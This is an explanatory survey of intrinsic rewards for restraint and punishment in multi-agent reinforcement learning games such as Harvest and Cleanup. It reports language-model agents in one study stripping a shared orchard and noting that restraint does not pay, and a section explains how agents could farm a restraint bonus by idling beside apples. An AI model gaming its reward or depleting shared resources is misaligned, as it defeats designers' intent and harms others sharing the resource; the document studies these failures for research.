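# Intrinsic rewards for restraint and norm enforcement in shared-resource multi-agent reinforcement learning

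## Why learning agents exhaust a shared resource

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. When the environment contains a renewable resource, such as a fishery or a grove of fruit trees, agents that pursue only their own rewards tend to use it up. Each agent keeps everything it takes, but all of them bear the loss of future growth. Economists call the human version of this problem the tragedy of the commons. One remedy is to add rewards beyond those the environment provides, either for leaving resources alone or for punishing agents that take too much.

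### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability, depending on the observation. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its rewards.

The usual formal model for several agents is the Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. In the partially observed version, each agent sees only part of the state. In the games relevant here, that part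 is a window of nearby grid cells, so a distant patch of apples can go bare without the agent seeing it.

Agent i learns to maximise its expected discounted return:

V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A common choice is 0.99, which *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) uses by default. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

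Each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also learning. An action that was rewarded early in training may stop being rewarded because the other agents have changed. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and it means the guarantees for single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

An agent can learn from the sum of two rewards. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, such as one point per apple eaten. Intrinsic reward is an extra term the designer adds, such as a bonus for leaving an apple uneaten or a penalty for getting more reward than its neighbours (a form of inequity aversion). Here, a self-interested learner is one whose intrinsic reward is zero.

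### Harvest and Cleanup

Most of the research uses two grid games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes both as standard benchmarks. The games' best-known rules come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which used groups of five agents.

In Harvest, agents walk around a field and eat apples, each worth 1 point. At each step, an empty cell grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two moves along the grid: 0 with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. Dense patches therefore regrow faster than thin ones. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Willis and colleagues point out that the whole patch will eventually grow back as long as a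 single apple survives.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river (Hughes and colleagues call it an aquifer) in another part of the map. On each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apple growth falls linearly as waste accumulates and reaches zero at 40%. Each episode starts with waste just past the point of zero growth, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the agent away from the apples.

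Both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit costs the shooter 1 point and the target 50; a miss costs nothing.

Regrowth rates differ between studies, which makes raw scores hard to compare. Perolat and colleagues used an earlier version of Harvest with faster regrowth. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version with much slower regrowth. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of such games for graphics processors, kept the Melting Pot rates.

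| Apples within distance 2 | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Melting Pot and SocialJax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

### What makes these games dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues test for a conflict between individual and group interests with a Schelling diagram, devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. They classify policies as cooperating or defecting. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples unpicked in thin patches, and in Cleanup it means cleaning. R_c(ℓ) is the average payoff of the cooperators when ℓ of the N agents cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) is the average payoff of the defectors. The diagram plots R_c(ℓ+1) and R_d(ℓ), the payoffs to one remaining agent from cooperating and from defecting when ℓ of the others cooperate.

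The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
- Everyone cooperating beats being exploited by defectors: R_c(N) > R_c(0). (With ℓ = 0 there is strictly no cooperator to average over, so the sensible reading is a lone cooperator among defectors.)
- Fear, greed or both are present. Fear means that defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate. Greed means that defecting pays more when most others cooperate.

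A social dilemma is *intertemporal* if, for every sufficiently small k, a defecting policy earns the most over the next k steps, whatever the other agents do.

Nobody can derive these curves on paper for a game with moving agents, so researchers estimate them by simulation. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators for Harvest by blocking some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. On the open Harvest map, it found that the motive to defect was fear. A single defector did severe damage by eating the last apple in patch after patch, but an agent whose companions all cooperated did better by cooperating too. In Cleanup, the motive was greed. Apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned, and once enough agents were cleaning, an agent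 earned more reward by picking apples than by joining them.

Fear without greed is a milder problem than the textbook commons, in which taking is the better choice whatever the others do. It suggests that a fully restrained group in Harvest could stay restrained if it ever formed. This is uncertain because the diagram compares only two trained policies, and a defector that took selectively might do better than one that takes everything.

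Three measures recur in reports of what a group achieved. Collective return is the total reward of all agents, or the average per agent or per step. In the Hughes version it includes fines, so a group can eat many apples and still score badly. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · Σ_i R_i)

R_i is agent i's total reward for the episode. E is 1 when all agents have equal totals and 0.2 when one of five agents takes everything. The formula is meaningless when fines push the group's total below zero. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats steadily over 1,000 steps scores near 500, and one that strips the field immediately scores far lower.

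### What self-interested learners did in 2017

Perolat and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory were the first to study this game with deep reinforcement learning. Each agent had its own neural network, which estimated the discounted return of every available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. None had an intrinsic reward. The agents had a time-out beam instead of a fining beam, and a hit removed the target from the game for 25 steps. A hit didn't directly change either agent's points, but the shooter spent time aiming that it could have spent eating.

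One agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, close to the best possible policy. This control shows that ordinary trial and error with a discount factor of 0.99 can produce restraint when no other agent is harvesting.

With several agents on a larger, open map, training passed through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents wandered and collected apples only when they ran into them. Apples stayed plentiful for roughly 900 episodes, and collective return was close to its highest level in training. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. In the second phase, tragedy, they had become good at finding apples and cleared the field faster than it could recover. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the field typically stopped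 producing apples after about 500 steps.

From about episode 1,500, in a phase Perolat and colleagues call maturity, the agents learned that when apples were scarce, removing a rival with the time-out beam left more for the shooter. They then began to fire even when apples were more abundant. Collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels because some agents were always in time-out, which left fewer to harvest the apples. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a later study of reputation in the same kind of game, concludes that sustainability came from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint.

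Further experiments support this reading. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent kept to a small territory, drove others out, maintained a healthy stock inside and earned more than the rest, who depleted most of the remaining map. Incomes became more unequal on maps with walled regions, where a single entrance made it easy to keep others out. The agent that first learned to guard a region could keep the largest share for a long time. The Schelling diagram for using the beam shows that, late in training, an agent did better with a policy that fired, no matter how many others held back. The stable outcome was therefore for all twelve to fire, although the group's average return was highest when seven of them did not.

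### The same failure with newer learners

The problem persists after almost a decade of better algorithms. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that makes successful actions more likely in small, controlled steps. On the open Harvest map, self-interested agents reached a return of 67, while agents that each received the group's total as their reward reached 420. In Cleanup, the self-interested agents scored zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, by Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), also found that plain PPO agents rarely cleaned the river. In its version of Harvest, agents with a benevolent term in their learning rule ate apples four times later on average than the plain learners and collected twice the return. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, by Wei,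 Ogura and colleagues (2026), the baseline learners rose quickly to an early peak in Harvest, but by the end of training they left hardly any apples on the map at the end of a game.

In *SocialJax*, rewarding every agent with the group's total works well in Harvest but less well in Cleanup. It scored 970 in Cleanup, compared with 1,780 when each agent counted another's point half as much as its own. A shared total weakens the link between an agent's actions and its reward, and it lets idle agents be rewarded for others' work. It also requires one designer to control every agent's rewards.

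Agents that keep written notes make the failure easier to interpret. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models in variants of both games with hidden rules. Each team of five played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each agent kept its notes from one trial to the next. All eight models exhausted the orchard in every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, correctly inferred that they should wait for regrowth and kept the apples going much longer than the rest. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial, after which the agents waited less. In almost all of their notes from the third trial on, they wrote that restraint was not worthwhile because others stripped the patches anyway. One entry reads: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

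When a single Claude agent shared the orchard with four other models, its advantage disappeared and the apples ran out as fast as in the weaker teams. These agents could describe the dilemma, so understanding that eating apples now leaves fewer for later was evidently not enough to prevent depletion.

### The value of one apple

A simplified calculation shows why. Take one apple standing alone in Harvest, under the 2018 rules, with 12 empty cells within distance 2. Suppose that all 12 cells can bear fruit, that agents eat each new apple as soon as it appears, that walking takes no time and that the episode never ends.

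Each empty cell has one apple nearby, so it grows a new one with probability 0.005 per step. The 12 cells together yield 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 new apples per step on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady flow is worth its per-step amount divided by 1 − 0.99, so a sole owner gets 0.06 / 0.01 = 6 by leaving the apple and 1 by eating it. If five agents split the flow equally, each receives 0.012 apples per step, worth 1.2, which is still slightly more than the 1 from eating the apple.

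If a rival eats the lone apple with probability 5% on each step, the flow survives each step with probability 0.95. The effective discount factor is then 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the sharer's expected discounted return falls to 0.012 / 0.0595, or about 0.2.

| Who benefits if the apple stays | Risk that a rival eats it, per step | Value of leaving it | Value of eating it now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
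| Sole owner | none | 6 | 1 |
| Sole owner | 5% | 1.0 | 1 |
| One of five equal sharers | none | 1.2 | 1 |
| One of five equal sharers | 5% | 0.2 | 1 |

For an agent sharing a patch, eating an apple becomes the better choice once the risk of another agent taking it reaches only about 0.2% per step. This is an example of the fear property, in which restraint is worthwhile if everyone practises it but not once anyone is likely to defect. Leibo and colleagues likewise note that in Melting Pot, an agent by itself has no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode is nearly over, whereas an agent in a group has reason to take it before someone else does. Restraint is even harder to justify at Melting Pot's growth rates. A lone apple is then worth 1.2 to a sole owner and 0.24 to one of five, so a group has to start holding back while its patches are still dense.

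The simplification leaves out a benefit of patience. If an owner left the new apples unpicked, each empty cell would soon have two or three nearby, and apples would regrow several times faster.

Waiting to harvest is hard to learn because the benefit is delayed, and because rivals both share it and put it at risk. These three obstacles need different remedies. Delay is the mildest. It would stop even a sole owner from waiting at a discount factor below 0.94, but not at 0.99, which fits the lone agent that learned sustainable harvesting in 2017. Rivalry causes most of the problem, and better foresight does not remove it, since an agent that predicts its rivals perfectly will eat the apple sooner. The Claude agents' notes look like an example of this.

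The remaining obstacle is that a learner does not have the numbers in the table. It must work out from experience which earlier action caused a later gain or loss, a task known as temporal credit assignment. Eating an apple always gives one point immediately. Waiting earns the sharer about one apple every 83 steps, and even if nobody touches the lone apple, there is a 30% chance that nothing grows in the next 20 steps. In the meantime, every agent takes dozens of other actions. When a patch dies, the agent receives no penalty; some apples just never appear, perhaps outside its window. A similar problem arises in Cleanup, where Guo and colleagues suggest in *OpenSocialJax* that agents who saw only their own apple rewards credited harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that had made it possible.

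### Why punishment does not arise by itself

If rivals are the main problem, the agents could in principle deter them. Both games give agents a way to punish each other, and a 50-point fine is far more than a thief can gain from one apple. The difficulty is getting an agent to impose the punishment.

In the example of the lone apple, one of the five sharers is the likely thief. Even if a single fine would stop the thief for good, an agent that fires and then waits ends up with 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 points. That is the same as it would have had by doing nothing, and less than the 1 point it could have had by eating the apple itself. An agent that waits while another fires gets the full 1.2, so each sharer other than the thief does best when another agent imposes the fine.

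Agents free-ride when they take too many apples or leave the river for others to clean. Second-order free-riders leave others to punish these agents, even if they show restraint themselves. Punishment that protects a shared resource is a public good, like cleaning the river. Self-interested agents do too little of either because the agent who acts gives up reward while the whole group benefits.

Learning makes the problem worse because the shooter loses its point immediately, while deterrence appears only after the target has been hit often enough to change its policy, which may take many episodes. By then the benefit is spread over the whole group and hard to trace to any one shot. Punishment also lowers the group's collective return at first, since each hit subtracts 51 points when fines are counted.

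The 2017 agents did learn to fire their beam, but they had the same incentive to hit a rival that was stripping the patch as one that was carefully leaving its last apple alone. In either case, removing the rival for 25 steps gave the shooter an immediate, private benefit, because it could eat the apples the rival would have eaten.

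## Paying agents directly for restraint

A designer can encourage restraint indirectly, for example by penalising an agent that earns more than its neighbours, or directly, by rewarding a specific act such as giving away a spare apple or running an appliance outside peak hours. The size of the reward and the conditions for earning it matter a great deal. Agents ignore a bonus that is too small, and they may give up harvesting to collect one that is too large.

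### The ethical gathering game

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, built a small apple game in which the less efficient of two agents often starves without help. The agents walk on a grid of 12 cells, three of which grow apples, and pick up an apple by stepping on its cell. If both step there at once, the more efficient agent always gets it. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. They share a donation box that holds up to 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version.

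The extrinsic reward covers gathering and survival, and the intrinsic reward covers the use of the box:

| Act or situation | Extrinsic reward | Intrinsic reward, before weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 | 0 |
| Picking up an apple from the ground | +1 | 0 |
| Donating with more than 10 apples, box not full | −1 | +0.7 |
| Donating with 10 apples or fewer | −1 | 0 |
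| Taking from the box with fewer than 10 apples | 0 | 0 |
| Taking from the box with 10 apples or more | 0 | −1 |
| Leaving the box alone | 0 | 0 |

Declining to take from the box earns nothing. The penalty discourages needless taking, and only donating earns a bonus.

An empty cell grows a new apple with probability 0.05 per step as long as no agent is standing on it, however few apples remain elsewhere. The agents therefore can't exhaust the supply, so the game tests whether they share, not whether they let a resource recover.

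### How large the weight has to be

Each agent learns from the sum

R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E)

Here R₀ is the extrinsic reward, R_N the penalty for needless taking and R_E the bonus for donating. The ethical weight w is the same for every agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest w that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best choice, since a larger w can make the ethical terms outweigh the agents' own goals.

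They begin by computing a target policy for each agent. This is the policy with the highest ethical return and, among policies that tie on that, the highest extrinsic return. In the gathering game, an agent following it collects 10 apples, donates its surplus until the box is full, and then keeps whatever else it finds. Next, they hold all the other agents to their target policies and compare the agent's own target policy with its next most ethical alternative. The two are equally good when

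w = (V₀′ − V₀) / (V_e − V_e′)

V₀ and V_e are the discounted extrinsic and ethical returns of the target policy, and the primed symbols are the same returns for the alternative policy. Agents need different weights, so the designer uses the largest.

*Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, works through a small example. Two agents are walking to their destinations, and one finds garbage in its way. It can push the garbage to a bin, which takes longer, or merely avoid pushing it at the other agent. For the left-hand agent, using the bin has an extrinsic value of −0.59 and an ethical value of 2.4, while the alternative has values of 0.59 and 0. The two options are equally good for this agent when the ethical value is multiplied by a weight of (0.59 +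 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.49. For the right-hand agent, the weight is (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.70. The designer adds a small margin to the larger weight and uses 0.71.

In the gathering game with a five-apple box and a discount factor of 0.8, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6, so both got 2.6. The weights for the one-apple and fifteen-apple boxes were 2.2 and 1.9. A single donation breaks even at a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, but the weight has to make the agent's whole policy the best one available. At 2.6, a donation earns 0.7 × 2.6 − 1 = 0.82 points, and needless taking carries a penalty of 2.6.

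### What the proofs guarantee

The main theorem applies if every agent has a policy that is the most ethical one whatever the others do, and that also gives the agent the highest extrinsic return among such policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some weight then makes this policy *dominant*, meaning that the agent can't do better with any other policy, whatever the others do. The workshop version has a stronger theorem. With a slightly larger weight, every Nash equilibrium is ethical. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.)

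The theorem shows that a sufficient weight exists. The procedure above can find it only if a weight that is enough when the other agents behave ethically is also enough when they don't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect this condition to hold where a few agents can meet the ethical goal for everyone, and they give Cleanup as an example.

Harvest looks like a case where the condition fails. In the lone-apple calculation, one of five sharers already does better by leaving the apple if the others leave it too, so a procedure that assumes restrained companions would set no bonus. With a 5% risk per step that a rival eats the apple, the agent would need a bonus worth at least 0.8. The computed weight would therefore maintain restraint in a group that already practices it, but would not be enough to establish it.

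### Survival in the small game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained both agents with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from every action in every state. They then ran the learned policies in 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version.

| Version | Weaker agent's apples | Stronger agent's apples | Apples left in the box | Runs in which both survived | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
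| No intrinsic reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Even the smallest box was enough for both agents to survive. The total number of apples stayed between 41 and 44, so the intrinsic reward redistributed apples without producing more. With the largest box, more than a third of the apples were unused at the end, because the bonus rewards donations until the box is full, whether or not anyone still needs them.

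Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tried agents that kept the two kinds of reward separate and always put the ethical one first. Both agents survived again, but the stronger one ended with about five fewer apples than it did under the weighted sum. When the agents put their own reward first, only the stronger one survived.

### The scaled-up versions

The exact method works only for small games in which agents see everything. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact calculations with neural-network learners. Its game has five agents, more than 10⁶⁴ possible states, a fifteen-apple box and a survival threshold of 40 apples. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. Two of the five agents are efficient in one version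 of the game, and four are in the other.

The method finds the weight by binary search. The designer trains agents with a weight halfway between 0 and 10, checks whether their total ethical return comes within 4 points of the target policy's, and repeats the process on the half of the range that contains the boundary between passing and failing weights. Six rounds of training narrowed the range to a width of less than 0.2. The resulting weight was 2.5 with two efficient agents and about 1.72 with four.

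Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained new agents independently with these weights. All five agents survived in 100% of runs with two efficient agents and in 98% with four. Without the intrinsic reward, all five survived in 10% and 66% of runs, respectively.

These learners are not proven to reach an equilibrium, and agents see only part of the map. The method also assumes that a single boundary separates weights that are too small from weights that work. Only an experimental check remains of the guarantee, and it is loose because it sums all agents' ethical returns. In the game with four efficient agents, the fifth agent had an extrinsic return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the target policy. The efficient agents had become faster at gathering and left it less. It still survived almost every time, but it was clearly worse off, which the group total does not show.

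*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, calculates the weight from the point where two policies are equally good, as in the small game. It trains one set of agents with a weight of 0 and another with a weight of 10. For the agent that needed the largest weight, the two policies tied at about 2.5, which the designers rounded up to 2.6. Survival of all five agents rose from 0% to 100%, and in 1,000 simulations no agent took from the box without needing to.

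In this version, the two efficient agents lost 32 and 13 points of extrinsic return compared with agents trained without the intrinsic reward, while the three inefficient ones gained between 176 and 237. The efficient agents were giving up their own reward for the bonus, so the bonus was changing their behavior. All five agents had lower extrinsic returns at a weight of 10 than at 2.6, which supports looking for the smallest weight that works. In the other 2025 game, too, weights of 5 or more reduced extrinsic returns and added little ethical return.

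### A bonus for taking turns with electricity

In the gathering game, an agent gets its bonus regardless of what the other agents do. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies a bonus that also depends on how others fare. The shared resource is cheap electricity. Software agents schedule household appliances, and the price per unit rises with total demand.

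In the simplest example, two households want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits ten hours, each pays $250 for electricity, and the one that waits also suffers $300 worth of inconvenience. The combined cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that waits is $50 worse off than if it hadn't. Neither household will wait unless it can expect the other to return the favour.

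A small game captures this. The entries are costs to the row household, so lower is better:

| | Other uses the preferred time | Other moves away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the preferred time | 1 | 0 |
| Move away | 1 + p | 2 + p |

The number p, between 0 and 1, reflects how inconvenient moving is, and it is 0.2 in the dollar example. In a single round, a household always does better by using its preferred time. If the households meet repeatedly, they can take turns.

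Perera and colleagues compare three strategies. One always uses the preferred time. The other two copy what the opponent did in the previous round, but one opens at the preferred time and the other opens by moving away. When these two copiers meet, they alternate. With discount factor γ, the average cost per round to the row strategy is:

| | Always preferred | Copier, opens preferred | Copier, opens away |
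| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always preferred | 1 | 1 | γ |
| Copier, opens preferred | 1 | 1 | γ(1+p)/(1+γ) − Ω(1−γ) |
| Copier, opens away | (1+p)(1−γ) + γ | (1+p)/(1+γ) − Ω(1−γ) | 2 + p |

The terms with Ω are the bonus. Setting Ω to zero gives the original game, in which opening away against a copier is worthwhile only if p < γ.

In the learning experiments, an agent receives the bonus for an episode only if three conditions hold:

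- It has cooperated, meaning that it accepted a higher cost than its best response to the others' schedules would have given it.
- Its own cost is below its average.
- The rest of the population's cost is below its average.

The bonus is then

I = Ω × C / R

where C is the agent's cost minus the cost of its best response, and R is its total cost for the episode. An agent can check all this from total demand and prices, without knowing anyone else's preferences.

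Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points with p = 0.5, using a population model in which strategies with lower costs spread. Without the bonus, most populations settled on always using the preferred time at a discount factor of 0.51, and more took turns at 0.95. With a bonus of Ω = 100, they took turns at both discount factors, which cut average costs by about 25%. In learning experiments with two simulated households, the bonus led agents to alternate. When each household had two appliances, agents with the bonus found the better of two equilibria more often.

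The bonus in these simulations was very large. At a discount factor of 0.51, it subtracts 49 from the cost of taking turns, in a game where no cost exceeds 2.5. The results show that a very large conditional bonus works, but they give little evidence of how small it could be. The bonus makes learners more likely to end up taking turns, but the bad outcome, in which both agents always use the preferred time, remains an equilibrium. An agent whose opponent never moves can't earn the bonus, so it has no reason to move either.

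### When agents with the bonus meet agents without it

Perera and colleagues then gave the bonus to only one of the two populations. The other kept the original costs and represented people or agents without the bonus, though no actual people took part. Both populations ended up with lower costs than when neither had the bonus. The researchers take this as evidence that households could adopt such agents one at a time.

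The savings were unequal at low discount factors because agents with the bonus were more likely to open by moving away. In the cost matrix for p = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.51, an agent that opens away has an average cost of 0.993 per round, compared with 1 without cooperation, while its opponent's cost is 0.507. The agent without the bonus therefore gets almost the entire benefit. At a discount factor of 0.95, the costs are 0.77 and 0.73, so the order of turns hardly matters.

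When γ < p, the argument for adopting the bonus alone fails, because an opponent without the bonus does better by never moving, and turn-taking stops. If both agents have the bonus, they may still alternate, but the one that opens away has a higher discounted cost than it would without cooperation (1.15 instead of 1 at a discount factor of 0.3). The bonus makes up for this in the agent's reward but does not reduce its owner's electricity bill.

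### Agents that sanction themselves

A designer can also have agents judge their own acts by general principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) did this with a berry-harvesting game in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, some colours are more plentiful than others, and agents can throw berries to each other.

After each action, the agent checks how it changed the group's total well-being (utilitarianism), the well-being of the worst-off agent (maximin) and the distance from perfect equality (egalitarianism). Each principle produces a self-sanction that depends on whether its measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agent averages the three self-sanctions to get F and learns from r′ = r + F, where r is the extrinsic reward.

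Agents with the combined sanction had a lower Gini coefficient than purely self-interested agents (0.37 against 0.43). Total berries rose from 69 to 79, and the worst-off agent had 2.8 berries instead of 2.1, though it had 3.2 when agents followed egalitarianism alone. Episodes lasted 107 steps instead of 95, where an episode ends when every agent has died or after 200 steps. These are preliminary averages without error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise.

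A self-sanction of this kind suits sharing better than conservation because it responds to immediate effects. Throwing a berry to a hungry agent improves that agent's well-being at once. Leaving a berry so that more can grow changes nobody's well-being on that step, so the agent that leaves it gets no credit.

### How agents can farm a restraint bonus

In Harvest, an agent shows restraint by leaving apples uneaten, which it can do on every step. If a designer gives an agent a bonus b for each step it stands by an apple without eating it, then standing there forever is worth b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b at a discount factor of 0.99. Eating the apple is worth 1, so any bonus above 0.01 makes standing there forever better than eating that apple.

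The break-even point is 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. It is 0.2 when γ is 0.8, as in the small gathering game, and 0.001 when γ is 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make agents more far-sighted also makes the same bonus ten times as valuable.

A bonus below 0.01 per step would often be too small to protect the apple. In the lone-apple calculation, the agent that shares with four others and faces a 5% risk per step needs a bonus worth 0.8 in total to prefer leaving the apple. The bonus stops if a rival eats the apple, so a bonus of b per step is worth b / 0.0595, and b has to be about 0.048. If the other agents then become restrained and the risk disappears, the same bonus is worth 4.8, or almost five apples, which is far more than the agent needs to stay restrained.

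The result also depends on how the designer counts apples. If the agent receives b whenever at least one apple is in reach, it can eat all the others and stay near the last one, which leaves the patch at the density where it grows most slowly. If the agent receives b for every apple in reach, it eats none of them. Either way, the group harvests much less than it could.

### Paying once, paying when stock is low, and paying for reciprocity

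One remedy is to give an agent a single bonus for each apple it leaves. A bonus slightly above 0.8 would be enough in the example, and the total could never exceed that amount times the number of apples. But if the bonus comes immediately, the agent can collect it, eat the apple on the next step and keep both rewards. The designer has to give the bonus later, for example once a new apple has grown nearby, or take it back if the agent eats the apple. Giving it later brings back some of the delay that made waiting hard to learn. The designer also has to track apples rather than visits. If every visit counts as a new opportunity, an agent can step away and return every second step, and the repeated bonuses of 0.8 become worth about 40.

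Donations can have the same problem, because an agent can undo them. In the ethical gathering game, an agent with plenty of apples could take one from a full box and put it back. Under the published rules this loses points, since the penalty for needless taking is 1 and the bonus for donating is only 0.7. The ratio between bonus and penalty matters, though Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that the exact bonus doesn't, because the procedure adjusts the weight w. They mention 2.34 as an alternative. With that bonus and their discount factor of 0.8, one round earns −w + 0.8 × (2.34w − 1) = 0.87w − 0.8, which is positive for any weight above about 0.92. The smallest sufficient weight might stay below that, but a large enough weight would make agents keep taking apples and returning them.

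Rewarding restraint only when stock is low better suits the way apples regrow in Harvest. Taking from a dense patch does little harm, so agents can eat freely there and receive the bonus only for sparing a thin patch. But the bonus stops when the patch recovers. In the lone-apple example, each of five sharers gets 0.012 apples per step. A bonus of 0.048 raises this to 0.060, so an agent gains from recovery only if its harvest would increase more than fivefold. Apples regrow in a cell four times as fast with two neighbouring apples as with one, which is not enough, and ten times as fast with three or more, which may be. An agent that doesn't look that far ahead would do better by eating the new apples and keeping the patch thin.

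The electricity study uses reciprocity as the remedy, which protects agents from being rewarded for letting others exploit them. Reciprocity is weakest at the start, when few agents are restrained. If each of four companions holds back with probability 0.9, all four do so 66% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, all four do so only 6% of the time, so the agent would rarely receive the bonus. Reciprocity also requires information about the other agents' behavior. Every household can see prices and total demand, whereas an agent in Harvest sees only the cells around it. Reciprocity alone also wouldn't stop all five agents from standing around an apple and collecting their bonuses.

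Perera and colleagues reward agents for results, so an agent can't earn the bonus by doing nothing. Its own costs and the other agents' costs both have to fall. Their learning algorithm also compares costs with moving averages, so once costs stop falling, an agent should receive the bonus only when they dip below average by chance. In their cost matrix, Ω(1 − γ) per round amounts to a single reward of Ω over the whole game. For Harvest, the equivalent would be to give the bonus when a thin patch has recovered and the agents near it have also eaten well.

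### Potential-based shaping

One kind of extra reward can't be farmed at all. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

on top of its extrinsic reward. Adding up these payments over time, with discounting, makes all the intermediate terms cancel:

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + … = −φ(s₀)

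The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by going around in circles. If the episode ends, this holds exactly only when the potential is zero at the end.

Suppose an agent is standing by an apple, and the potential is c while the apple is there and 0 once it is gone. If the agent eats the apple, it immediately receives a shaping reward of −c. If it leaves the apple, it receives −0.01c on every step at a discount factor of 0.99, which also adds up to −c after discounting. The shaping reward lowers both returns equally, so the agent's best choice doesn't change.

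Potential-based shaping leaves the dilemma in place because it changes each agent's return by a constant, so the agent's best response to the others stays the same. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it preserves a single agent's optimal policies, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that it preserves the Nash equilibria of games with several agents, as *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) recounts. The ethical weight does change what is best for an agent, which is how it gets efficient agents to donate.

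Shaping can still make learning faster. The sole owner of a lone apple does better by leaving it, but the benefit arrives slowly. A potential that falls when the apple disappears penalizes the owner immediately for eating it, so the owner can learn sooner to leave it. Shaping doesn't change the best choice for the sharer who faces a 5% risk, which is still to eat.

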